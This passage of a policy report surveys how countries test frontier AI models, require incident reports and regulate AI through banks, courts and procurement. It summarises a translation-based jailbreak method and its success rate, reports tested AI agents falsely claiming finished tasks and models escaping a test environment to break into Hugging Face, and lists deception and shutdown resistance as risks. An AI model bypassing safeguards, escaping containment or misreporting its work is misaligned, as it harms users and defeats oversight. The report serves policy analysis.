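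Most of the 136 provisions would not produce independent evidence even if they were binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some offer a choice between the two. The great majority specify a kind of test but not which benchmark to use or what counts as failing, so a company could comply by running an easy test and filing the result.

The tests closest to catastrophic risk are also the rarest. Only the EU's Code of Practice and the British institute's published approach mention human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do. If a model gives a correct answer about growing a virus, but a novice could find the same answer in a library within an hour, the uplift is small. Testing this properly means comparing people with and without the model, which takes volunteers, specialists and time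 that a small institute may lack.

Schwab and colleagues also found that eleven jurisdictions have a testing body, and only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The other institutes can publish their findings or tell a ministry, but they cannot make the developer change the model.

This count covers only the institutes' own powers, not those of other government bodies. The Korean institute could pass its results to the science ministry, which can issue orders under the Framework Act, although the ministry has suspended fines. The Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* says the institute will work directly with regulators, who enforce existing laws on consumer rights and online safety. Australia now also plans mandatory tests. But relying on regulators works only if one of them has power over the problem. A consumer agency can punish a false claim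 about a chatbot, but a model that helps with nerve agents may not break any consumer law.

### Would penalties drive developers away?

An institute that cannot impose penalties may learn more from developers than a regulator would. A developer that shares an unreleased model exposes weaknesses that its own staff may have missed. If the same officials could fine the company for those weaknesses, its lawyers would want to approve every document and sit in on every meeting. The developer might provide only what the law required and stop mentioning its researchers' concerns. It could also delay the model's release in that country, which would leave the institute with nothing to test in advance.

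Britain's early record gives this argument some support. Its institute got access to models that developers had no legal duty to provide, and its testers published unflattering findings about AI agents without losing their relationship with those developers. Araujo and colleagues describe the first institutes' closeness to industry as productive, but also report a concern that it could affect their impartiality.

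The European experience suggests that penalties do not end voluntary cooperation. In spring 2026, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, and OpenAI decided to give the Commission its specialised cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both companies knew then that the AI Office would gain the power to fine them in August. However, the EU was offered Mythos later than Britain got it, and the EU's large market gave the companies another reason to cooperate. A small country with a penalty clause should therefore not expect the same treatment.

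Relying on cooperation without penalties can limit what an institute publishes, as South Korea shows. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said in June that it would publish as much as possible from future tests unless the company refused, and that it might conceal some models' names at a company's request. A developer can thus keep the most useful result from the public. For example, a hospital choosing between two models gains little from learning that a tested model leaks patient records if the model's name is withheld.

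Governments can partly avoid this choice by separating the testers from the people who impose fines. The testers could promise not to pass on what a developer volunteers, except where someone is in immediate danger, while a regulator keeps its own power to demand documents. That protects candid conversation, but the regulator may have to discover problems the testers have already found. A promise not to punish is worth offering when an institute has no access, but it is unlikely to persuade a developer whose own government has asked it to wait.

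### What testers outside the frontier countries can find

Developers and the British institute do much of their testing in English. A tester in London may never think to check whether a model protects a Korean resident registration number as carefully as an American social security number, but a tester in Seoul would check right away. The tester in Seoul would also think to check for frauds that imitate local banks and insults that sound harmless when translated literally.

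Gaps of this kind can matter outside the country where people speak the language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79 percent of requests, compared with less than 1 percent in English. The method needed only translation software, so an attacker anywhere could have used it. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

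The international network of AI safety institutes has organised joint tests partly to look for such differences. Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. American, British and Singaporean testers ran its first exercise, a trial on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text.

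Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025, and all the original members except the United States took part. Participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. They used another AI model to evaluate the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the evaluations.

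The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, which makes this work harder to automate. A judge that misses harmful answers in Telugu would make the model look safer in that language than it is. The participants concluded that future tests needed translations adapted to local culture, better instructions for the AI judge and clearer guidance for the human reviewers.

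Six thousand prompts, spread evenly over nine languages other than English and five types of harm, come to about 130 for each combination of language and harm. If a model gives a harmful answer to 10 percent of those 130, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a safeguard that stops working in one language, but not to reliably tell a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 13 percent.

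A third exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools such as email and databases to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The testers used both open and closed models, and focused more on how to test agents well than on comparing the models' scores.

The Korean and Singaporean institutes then jointly tested agents for the risk of leaking data, and South Korea published the results in June 2026. Agents following ordinary instructions sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information by mistake. Agents that were good at the task were not always careful with the data, and some reported finishing a task when they had not used the tool it required. An office worker could easily miss such a false report because it looks the same as a true one.

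Singapore also ran a red-teaming event on cultural bias in late 2024. It brought 54 participants from nine Asian countries to Singapore, and more than 300 others took part online. Working in English and their own languages, they tried to get four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Singapore's SEA-LION, to express stereotypes about groups in their societies. Participants chose how to prompt the models, so the event was better at discovering kinds of bias than at measuring how often ordinary users would encounter them.

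None of this requires early access. Kenya took part in the multilingual exercise alongside much richer countries, and its testers could judge answers in Kiswahili that most of the other testers could not read. A frontier developer can't easily replace knowledge of a country's languages with more computing power, although it can hire speakers if it thinks the market is worth it.

### Did any of the results change a model?

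There is good evidence that British testing has changed safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to further training of the systems that monitor what users ask. Anthropic described similar work with British and American testers, who found ways around the filters that block dangerous requests. These testers had close contact with the companies and more information than ordinary customers get. But the companies chose which successes to describe, and most of the changes they described were to the protections around a model.

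By contrast, no developer is publicly known to have retrained a model, delayed a release or altered a filter because of the multilingual exercises, though one may have used the findings without saying so. This is not surprising, because the participants worked largely on open-weight models that were already public and wanted to improve their own methods. A report about an older model also arrives when its developer is busy with the next one.

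South Korea's agreement with OpenAI offers a better chance of a visible effect. The two sides plan to use the institute's own Korean-language data in joint tests, so OpenAI will see the failures directly. The institute could record which prompts produced dangerous answers, give OpenAI a few months to respond, and then test the public version with the same prompts and new ones of the same kind. The new prompts are needed because a developer can block a known list without fixing the underlying weakness. The second test would cost little and need no special access, and publishing both sets of results would show whether telling OpenAI had made any difference.

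## Does a duty to report AI incidents work when the developer is abroad?

Tests cannot find every failure, because people will use a model in ways that no tester tried. The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. Reporting duties are supposed to bring the serious ones to a government's attention. A developer's home country may also hear of a failure from former employees, investors or local journalists, but a country further away may have only the report. Australia did not learn until September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal in June.

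### The four elements of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four elements: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The EU's privacy law has all four. A company that suffers a data breach must tell a named authority within 72 hours or risk a fine.

The duty fails in different ways depending on what the law leaves out. If the law names no recipient, a company can write to any ministry, and nobody there is responsible for reading the report. If it is vague about which incidents count, the company decides what is serious enough to report. If it sets no fixed deadline, the regulator has to argue in each case that a report came too late. Schwab and colleagues argue that a company cannot break a duty without a fixed deadline, which slightly overstates the problem, since a court could still find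 that six months was too long. And if there is no penalty for staying silent, a company that expects bad publicity has a good reason not to report.

A penalty for failing to report an incident also depends on someone discovering the failure. Kenyan officials may hear from a doctor or relative if a chatbot's advice injures someone in Nairobi, but they probably wouldn't hear about the theft of a model in San Francisco. The threat of a fine is therefore weakest for incidents that a country that copies the rule can't detect itself.

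The table compares five rules, drawing on Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the text of California's SB 53 and, for the other three, the survey by Schwab and colleagues.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the authority where the incident occurred | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Fines |
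| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fines |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Up to $1 million, for large developers only |
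| India, cyber-incident rule | Affected organisations, to the national cyber-response team | Cyber incidents, including attacks that use AI to exploit software flaws | 6 hours | None in the guidance on AI |
| South Korea, financial guidance | Financial companies, to their supervisor | An AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur | "Immediately" | None |

India has the shortest deadline, but its rule covers cyberattacks, so most AI model failures would not have to be reported. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the closest match for a country worried about frontier models. It sets no fixed deadlines, but the EU's Code of Practice does for companies that sign it. Article 73 may apply to few systems for now because the EU has postponed its main high-risk requirements.

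SB 53 has all four elements, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it is unclear what will follow from a report. The statute requires the emergency office to review each report but doesn't say what the office should do next.

### Three provisions with a deadline and a consequence

In the twenty jurisdictions they surveyed, Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious incidents, and recorded 78 absences. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting rule of their own, including France and Germany, where EU law applies instead. The United Arab Emirates had no reporting provisions, despite having 32 in the survey's other areas. The only British provision in operation calls for companies to have reporting procedures, but does not call for them to report anything.

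Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence for failing to report, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law: Article 73, and a paragraph added in 2026 that applies the same deadlines and fines to some providers who report to the AI Office instead. The third requires Brazil's courts to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours or face corrective action.

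Outside the EU, no provider in the sample is yet legally required to report serious AI incidents. The only binding rule there that applies to a private company is India's rule for online intermediaries, which lose their legal protection for users' content if they fail to act. South Korea's Framework Act provides for reports on safety measures for the most advanced models but creates no channel for reporting incidents. A draft rule that might add one was out for consultation when the survey closed.

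*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also names the EU and California as the only jurisdictions that required AI-specific incident reports by May 2026. It adds that no other jurisdiction encouraged voluntary reports. That claim seems to conflict with India's 2025 guidelines, which propose a national database for such reports.

A reporting channel can also exist without anyone using it. Qiao and colleagues scored countries partly on whether the government had published a record, since 2024, of receiving or handling a specific AI incident. An online reporting form, which a ministry can set up in a week, would not meet this indicator on its own.

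### A malfunction in a hospital

Suppose a hospital outside the EU uses a Californian company's model to summarise patients' notes. After an update, some summaries leave out a drug the patient already takes. A doctor relies on one of these summaries and prescribes a drug that reacts badly with the omitted one, and the patient nearly dies. The original records are intact, the software never stopped working, and nobody attacked it.

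The country has no law on AI incidents, but it has several older channels. The last two rows depend on its health law.

| Existing channel | What it waits for | Does this case trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | A breach of personal data | No |
| Cybersecurity | An attack or intrusion | No |
| Service continuity | An outage | No |
| Financial supervision | Trouble at a supervised firm, or a suspicious payment | No |
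| Medical devices | Harm from a regulated device | Only if the software counts as one |
| Patient safety | Harm during treatment | Probably, as a medication error |

The software may not count as a medical device if the developer sells it as a general office tool. If it does count, a copy of Article 73 might still not cover the incident. For medical devices, paragraph 10 of the article limits the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental-rights law, because separate EU device rules already require reports of deaths and serious injuries. A country that copied this paragraph without having such device rules would exempt those deaths and injuries from reporting.

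The patient-safety channel is the most promising, but whoever fills in the form will probably write that a doctor prescribed the wrong drug and not mention the model or its update. The health ministry then files the report with hundreds of other medication errors, and the developer never hears of it. California won't hear of it either, because one patient's injury is far below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic harm and nobody lost control of the model.

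Adding a few words to the form could fix much of this. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes, so it can identify those cases within an existing system. A health ministry could likewise ask whether staff had used AI, which product and version they used, and which model the product ran on. The hospital can find out the model from its supplier when it signs the contract.

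A country with an AI law also needs a way to receive incident reports. South Korea has suspended most investigations under its Framework Act, but the US International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life. If the patient had died in Seoul, the science ministry could have investigated, but only if someone had told it that a model was involved.

### Events that only the developer sees

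The hospital would know that a patient fell ill, but not that someone had stolen the model or that the model had given a stranger useful advice on growing a pathogen. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that current laws often miss such events because most of their triggers require confirmed harm. Under SB 53, a developer need not report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless it results in death or injury, which may happen months after the theft.

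California's SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident even if nobody is injured when a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the escape under that law.

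Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should always be reported, even if no one has been harmed. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox, without waiting for an outbreak. Their list for AI includes stolen weights, help with a mass-casualty weapon, and a developer's loss of control over its model. They tested eight criteria, including this one, on ten cases. They classed five as needing an international response and two as needing an alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The test was small, the designers judged their own work, and two of them also worked on the twenty-jurisdiction survey. Their criticism of the existing triggers is more reliable, since anyone can check it against the statutes.

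Near misses, in which a failure could have caused serious harm but didn't, are harder to define. No jurisdiction in the survey has a binding duty to report them. The EU's Code of Practice defines the term but leaves the provider to judge whether a near miss has seriously weakened its case that the model is safe. If the provider decides it has, the AI Office may learn of it through an updated safety document. Korea's financial guidance goes further, since it also covers cases where a bank only fears that an incident may occur, but a bank that ignores the guidance faces no penalty.

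Under India's guidelines, reports to its proposed database should carry no threat of penalty. This conflicts with the four-element test but makes sense for near misses, because a developer that expects to be punished for near misses has less reason to look for them. A country can promise not to punish near misses that companies report promptly and still fine a company that hides a death.

### Asking for reports that already exist

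A small country may be unable to discover these events itself, but the developer may already have reported them to authorities elsewhere. The country could require any developer that offers a model there to send it a copy of each serious-incident notice filed in the EU or the United States. This would take the developer little effort, so a company might comply even where the likely fine is small. The country would still not receive notices of incidents that the original rules don't cover, such as the case of the hospital patient in California.

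The request has to go to the developer because California is unlikely to help. SB 53 lets state officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot get them through records requests, and that even the versions legislators see may omit companies' trade secrets. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, which SB 53 requires to be anonymous. If the summary gives the number of incidents, a country that has borrowed the rule can compare it with the number of copies of reports it has received. A gap would give officials a reason to ask about the difference, though it would not prove that a company had broken the rule, since some incidents may involve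 models not offered in that country.

The EU may not pass reports on to the country where the harm occurred either. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, so the Commission receives cases from all 27 member states. But the 2026 amendments send some reports straight to the AI Office, mainly when one company developed both the model and the system built on it. The Office must then inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. The new paragraph doesn't mention the state where the harm occurred. A country outside the EU should not expect better treatment unless it negotiates an agreement.

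Such a country could offer its own incident records in return. Schwab and colleagues take up Iradukunda's proposal that a country keep a database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code, and share it with the AI Office. The Office could then use its powers over the developer, which the smaller country would struggle to match. Using the same categories would let an official in Brussels compare a Kenyan case with a French one. The European Commission has also published a draft reporting form for high-risk systems and wants its approach to match the OECD's common framework, so a country copying the regime need not design a form from scratch.

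Iradukunda warns that the better-resourced partner in such an arrangement tends to set the agenda, and that the AI Office has too few resources for its own work. The Office could reasonably deal with European cases first. Kenya also has to collect cases before it can share them, and the reporting channel promised in its 2025 strategy did not yet exist when the survey closed.

### Patterns across several developers

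Every reporting rule in the survey covers one organisation's own model, service or use of AI. None makes a public body responsible for combining reports about different developers' models. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as an aim, but a pattern can be invisible in any single report. Three hospitals might each buy software from a different supplier and record one medication error. If all three products run on the same model, only someone who has all three reports and knows which model was involved can see the connection.

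Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A small country has an advantage because one health ministry can read the reports from all its hospitals, while a developer rarely sees what went wrong with a rival's model. EU financial firms already have to group technical incidents that share a cause. A health ministry could do the same with a spreadsheet and someone to check it each week.

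Some harms never produce a separate incident. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health crisis, which Gomez and colleagues put at around 500,000 people. In a country with three million weekly users, the same rate would mean about 2,100 people. The true number could be quite different, and only OpenAI can count them. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and investigate when losses rise above a set level. The country could ask OpenAI for the local figure every three months. If that figure rose from 2,100 to 4,000 with no change in the number of users, officials would have reason to call the company, even if no single conversation met a legal definition of a serious incident.

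## Which rules work without reaching the developer?

Rules for hospitals, banks, courts and government offices are easier to borrow than rules for developers, because the organisations that must obey are inside the country and some authority already has power over them. A health ministry can tell a public hospital to record every AI product it uses, and the hospital will normally comply because the ministry funds it and can replace its managers. If the ministry asks OpenAI how many local users show signs of a mental health crisis, OpenAI may decline to answer.

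### Old regulators with new duties

Schwab and colleagues found that 25 of the 101 instruments in their survey govern a single field of activity, such as banking or elections, rather than AI in general. Those 25 contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Financial services has the most, with 21, followed by digital services (17), criminal law (12), elections (11), the courts (10), children's safety (9), health (8), cybersecurity (5) and competition (4). All 97 come from ten jurisdictions, and the other ten have no single-sector instrument that met the survey's criteria.

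The survey lists 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. Only four of the 31 bodies that governments created specifically for AI have enforcement powers, and one of those four, Kenya's commissioner's office, is only proposed. A country that gives an AI duty to its central bank doesn't have to set up a new regulator or persuade banks to take that regulator seriously.

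An existing regulator may also have a way to detect breaches. Schwab and colleagues recorded 39 absolute bans on some use, capability or result of AI, typically in criminal statutes and ethics charters, and 27 of them include no method of detecting a breach. Conditional bans include one more often, because most belong to regimes that already have supervisors.

| Instrument | Who must show what | Who checks | Cost of refusing |
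|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's purchasing guideline | Ministries assess the risks of their AI systems; suppliers provide what the contract demands | The ministry's chief AI officer and the Digital Agency; an advisory board for high-risk uses | A supplier may lose the contract |
| UAE central bank guidance | Financial institutions document how they govern AI and arrange yearly security reviews of outside AI suppliers | The central bank | Pressure from the supervisor and, at worst, loss of the licence |
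| New South Wales AI Assessment Framework | State agencies assess their uses of AI and adopt suitable safeguards | The agency itself; a review committee for high-risk uses | The agency breaks a government order; a supplier may lose the sale |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Courts assess the impact of their AI and report harmful events | Auditors and the courts' own administration | Corrective action |
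| Australia's internet services standard | Suppliers of certain internet services assess risks | Online safety authorities | Enforcement under online safety law |

### Japan: safety conditions in a contract

In May 2025, Japan's government issued rules for its own purchases of generative AI. It approved a second version in June 2026, which the Digital Agency, the body that oversees government IT, published as *The Guideline for Japanese Government's Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2026). The new version's effective date is 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI for evolution and innovation*.

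The guideline binds officials and places no direct duty on companies. The officials who plan and run a system have to secure the supplier's cooperation through the tender, the contract and their supervision of the work. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who uses a scoring sheet to help decide whether a proposed use is high-risk. The sheet covers how much damage a wrong answer could do, who will use the system, and whether an official judges the output before anyone acts on it. A tool that automatically answers emails counts as high-risk if no official reads the replies before it sends them, even when the subject is routine and only one ministry uses the tool.

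If a use is probably high-risk, the officer reports it to an advisory board of outside experts and officials, in which Japan's AI safety institute takes part. The board can recommend changes, but the officer makes the final decision about the risk level. The Digital Agency also reviews ministries' plans as part of its oversight of government IT. So the main check comes from inside the ministry that wants the system, although outsiders see the riskier projects.

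The guideline applies to suppliers through two check sheets. According to the Digital Agency's summary of the first version, officials use these sheets to write specifications and negotiate contracts, and they periodically verify the system's safety and quality once it is in service. In March the Digital Agency (2026) proposed adding examples of safeguards, testing tools and benchmarks, along with clearer ways to define what the supplier must deliver. These additions would make it harder for a supplier to meet a vague testing requirement with an easy test.

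This is one way guidance can become binding without being law. The guideline imposes no legal duty on companies, but if an official includes a condition from the check sheet in a contract, the government can enforce it like any other term once the contract is signed. A company that refuses the condition loses the sale but can still sell to everyone else in Japan.

The guideline's conditions mostly concern evidence, which a Californian supplier can provide as well as a Japanese one. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument that favours domestic suppliers. Location still matters for some services. Officials who want to use a service such as DeepSeek must first seek advice from the national cybersecurity office, because a foreign government might inspect or seize data on servers in its territory.

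Some of the checks cover the cloud platform but not the AI models on it. When handling confidential information, ministries must normally choose a cloud service from ISMAP, a government list of security-assessed services. A cloud company can register the platform on which it offers AI models without registering each model. Officials must still apply the guideline to a listed service, because a secure platform can host a model that gives dangerous or unreliable answers.

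The guideline also leaves out systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, where a mistake could be especially serious. Its rules on oversight and incidents cover AI agents, but it sets no detailed measures for buying them.

There is little evidence yet of its effect. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* reports a survey in which about 90 percent of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025, when the first version was four months old, with no reported risk incidents. The survey suggests that the rules did not deter agencies from using AI, but the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because officials have to recognise an incident before they can report it.

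### The United Arab Emirates: guidance with a licence behind it

In February, the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE, 2026) announced guidance on how licensed financial institutions should use AI. Its principles include fairness, transparency, human oversight and data protection, according to Middle East AI News' *CBUAE issues AI consumer protection guidance for financial sector*. The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026) reports that each institution should have a documented system for governing AI. Schwab and colleagues add that qualified outside reviewers should examine the cybersecurity of each institution's AI suppliers every year.

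Banks already review their other technology suppliers in this way. But a frontier developer is unlikely to admit reviewers from every bank, so many banks will probably have to accept a report that the developer commissioned for all its customers. A bank can refuse to buy if the report is poor, but it has little way to learn what the developer chose to leave out.

The law firms Pinsent Masons, in *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, and Hadef & Partners (2026) both describe the guidance as non-binding but expect financial institutions to take it seriously. Frederik Bisbjerg's analysis explains how it could have legal consequences anyway. The guidance uses "should" instead of "shall", but it draws on binding rules about personal data, consumer protection, outsourcing and the management of financial models, and it describes what the central bank expects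 of a well-run institution. A serious failure to follow it could therefore be penalised as poor governance under an older regulation.

An expert who reviewed the UAE findings for Schwab and colleagues went further, arguing that the note works as hard law because an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. The central bank would rarely need to revoke a licence, because a supervisor can ask about the missing safeguards at the next routine meeting and keep asking until the institution adds them.

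All five financial instruments in the survey are soft law, yet 15 of their 21 provisions count as enforceable. Finance accounts for about one-twentieth of all provisions in the survey but more than a quarter of the 55 enforceable soft-law provisions. This is partly because Schwab and colleagues classify a "should" as enforceable when the body that issued it has enforcement powers, so almost any guidance from a bank supervisor would qualify. None of the 15 come from India's financial instrument, because it is an advisory committee's report. The count shows where a government could compel someone, but not whether any bank has changed its behaviour.

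Chile's national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI, and companies at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean shopping and service websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. This is one person's account, and some companies may have had other reasons for the change. Still, the recommendation seems to have made AI use more visible to customers while Chile's general AI bill was stalled in Congress.

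Another country could copy the UAE's guidance quite easily, since nearly every country has a bank supervisor. It would gain less if its banks were used to ignoring that supervisor. As with the Basel rules, it would also need staff who could tell a careful assessment of an AI system from one that is merely long.

### Governments and courts as users

The Australian state of New South Wales has made risk assessment compulsory for its own agencies. A government circular requires them to use the AI Assessment Framework whenever they design, buy or use a system containing AI, according to Apolitical, a publisher for public servants. Agencies must also register every use and appoint an official to oversee compliance, techpartner.news reports in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*. Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI told Digital NSW that an agency can run the assessment at any stage from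 first idea to deployment.

NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* classes a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services as high-risk because it could collect sensitive personal data and influence the advice people receive. The agency responsible for the chatbot must assess its effect on privacy, arrange security and legal reviews, and make sure that disabled people can use it. It must also send the project to a committee of independent experts and public servants. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* states that the committee only advises and the agency makes the final decision. The agency can therefore reject the committee's advice without breaking the rules.

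The framework also covers some dangers that people usually associate with frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues raise the question of whether a system resists being shut down, deceives people, colludes with other systems or tries to preserve itself. An agency buying a finished product can't study how the developer trained the model, so it must test the product or rely on the developer's report. If the answers are worrying, the agency can restrict what the system may do or choose another system.

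The New South Wales committee provides the clearest evidence that a rule of this kind changes conduct. Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee approved a dozen projects in its first year, and that every one needed changes to pass. One was a facial matching project meant to speed up checks on people who work with children. Some of the changes may have been small, and agencies might have made a few of them anyway, but the fact that every project needed changes suggests that the review was more than a formality.

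Those reviews took place under an earlier version of the framework, compulsory since March 2022. It required agencies to refer a project to the committee if its risk was still mid-range or higher after they had tried to reduce it, according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024). Agencies now refer uses that they rate as high or critical risk. The two scales may not match, so it is hard to know whether the committee will see a smaller share of projects. If it does, the framework will rely more on agencies rating their own plans honestly.

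In 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice issued Resolution 615, its rules for AI in the courts. The resolution is the only single-sector instrument in the survey that covers all four areas, from risk assessment to incident reporting. Courts must assess the impact of the AI they use, and auditors must examine those assessments.

A court that finds a serious fault can stop using the product, which protects people with cases before it. This is less help to someone who distrusts the courts as a whole, because the judiciary is checking itself. Schwab and colleagues point out that when one part of a state reports to another, the reports create a record but don't make anybody answerable to anyone outside the state. Their survey covers the resolution's text, not the courts' behaviour, so it is unclear whether judges or court managers have changed what they do.

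### Australia's rule for internet services

Australia's 2024 standard for designated internet services is binding secondary legislation made under an online safety statute. It is one of only five binding instruments in the survey that define general-purpose AI or a similar class of AI. Schwab and colleagues found one duty in the standard to assess large-scale risks. That duty falls on the supplier of an internet service, not the supplier of the model behind it.

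A developer that runs its own chatbot supplies both the model and the service, so a rule of this type may reach it as a service provider. The blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia suggest that such a rule can change the service but may not change the model, since xAI restricted the service but announced no retraining of the model.

Rules about services work less well for open-weight models. A website that offers such a model to the public may have to assess the risks, but people can also download the model and run it at home without a service.

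### Harms beyond the reach of these rules

None of these routes gives a country control over what a model can do. Of the 97 single-sector provisions, 25 apply to providers, and only four of those deal with evaluating the general-purpose model. Three are Singaporean, one is British, and none is enforceable. A bank can stop a model from approving loans, but the model is just as capable when a criminal uses it elsewhere. A large customer might persuade a developer to add filters or keep the customer's data separate. Several governments buying on the same terms would have more influence, but the developer could still give them a special version and leave its main product unchanged.

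The survey's prohibitions have a similar bias. Ninety of the 127 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Only one prohibition covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Other bans may exist in defence and national security law, which the survey left out. But lawmakers have clearly found it easier to extend an old offence, such as making sexual images of children, than to define a forbidden capability.

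These rules therefore do little to reduce the main global risks. A developer could lose control of a model during testing, thieves could steal its weights, or someone could use it to develop a pathogen, all without involving a bank, court or ministry in the country concerned. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because financial supervisors can press banks to prepare for attacks that use a model, even though they can't make the model worse at finding software flaws. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience.

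Even inside a supervised firm, a rule covers only the harms that the regime it belongs to was built for. The same limit affects incident reports sent through financial or cyber channels. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer accurate instructions for making a toxin. Financial consumer protection may not cover this, because the customer has lost no money, the bank has treated nobody unfairly and no data has leaked.

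The same rules can do a lot to reduce ordinary local harms. They give someone a reason to check whether a system wrongly refuses benefits, exposes tax records, treats borrowers unfairly or misleads a judge. Such failures may never interest a frontier developer's safety team, especially if they depend on how a local office connected the model to its own records. The office can correct them without the developer's help.

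These rules don't cover people whom no authority supervises. A self-employed translator or a start-up that needs no licence can use the same model without anyone reviewing the choice. The survey recorded no education provisions because the school guidance it examined did not address harms severe enough to count. Strict rules can even push work outside supervision. If a bank's approved assistant is slow, an employee may paste a customer's file into a personal chatbot account, and the authority can act only if it finds out.

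## When can a country rely on another regulator's findings?

A bank supervisor can make banks assess the AI they buy, but it usually has no staff who can examine a frontier model. It could use the findings of an authority that has them. Medicines regulators routinely do this and call it regulatory reliance. They give significant weight to another regulator's assessment but remain responsible for their own decisions. A country that does the same doesn't have to copy the whole institution that produced the assessment.

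### From shared work to recognition

The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages all medicines regulators, including well-funded ones, to rely on other regulators' assessments. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) describes several forms of reliance, which differ in how much work the relying regulator still does. The right-hand column below adds possible equivalents for AI.

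| Form | What the relying regulator does | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint assessment or work-sharing | Divides the review with other regulators, then decides for itself | Two institutes test one model, each on different dangers |
| Abridged assessment | Reviews the data with the help of a foreign report | An institute repeats a sample of British tests |
| Confirming applicability | Checks whether the foreign conclusions hold in local conditions | A ministry checks the safeguards in its own language |
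| Verifying sameness | Checks that the product is the one the other regulator assessed | An agency checks the model version and its filters |
| Recognition | Accepts the foreign decision without a further assessment | A country treats a foreign clearance as its own |

WHO wants regulators to verify that a product is the same one the other regulator assessed, whichever form of reliance they use. Recognition usually needs binding law, and mutual recognition takes longest to arrange because each side must first show that its system is equivalent to the other's. The national regulator always keeps some tasks, such as monitoring side effects and policing the local market.

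### Faster approvals in South Africa

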